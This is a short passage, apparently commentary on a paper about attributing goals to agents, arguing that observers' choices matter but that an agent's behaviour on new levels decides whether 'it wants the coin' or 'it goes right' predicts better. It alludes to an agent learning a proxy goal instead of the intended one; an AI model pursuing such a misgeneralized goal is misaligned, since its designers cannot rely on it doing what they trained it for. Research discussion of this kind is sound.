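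The paper is right that the result depends on the observer's choices, as Orseau and colleagues had already accepted for their own test. But some goal descriptions are still better than others. Once we decide to compare "it wants the coin" with "it goes right", the agent's behaviour on new levels determines which predicts better.
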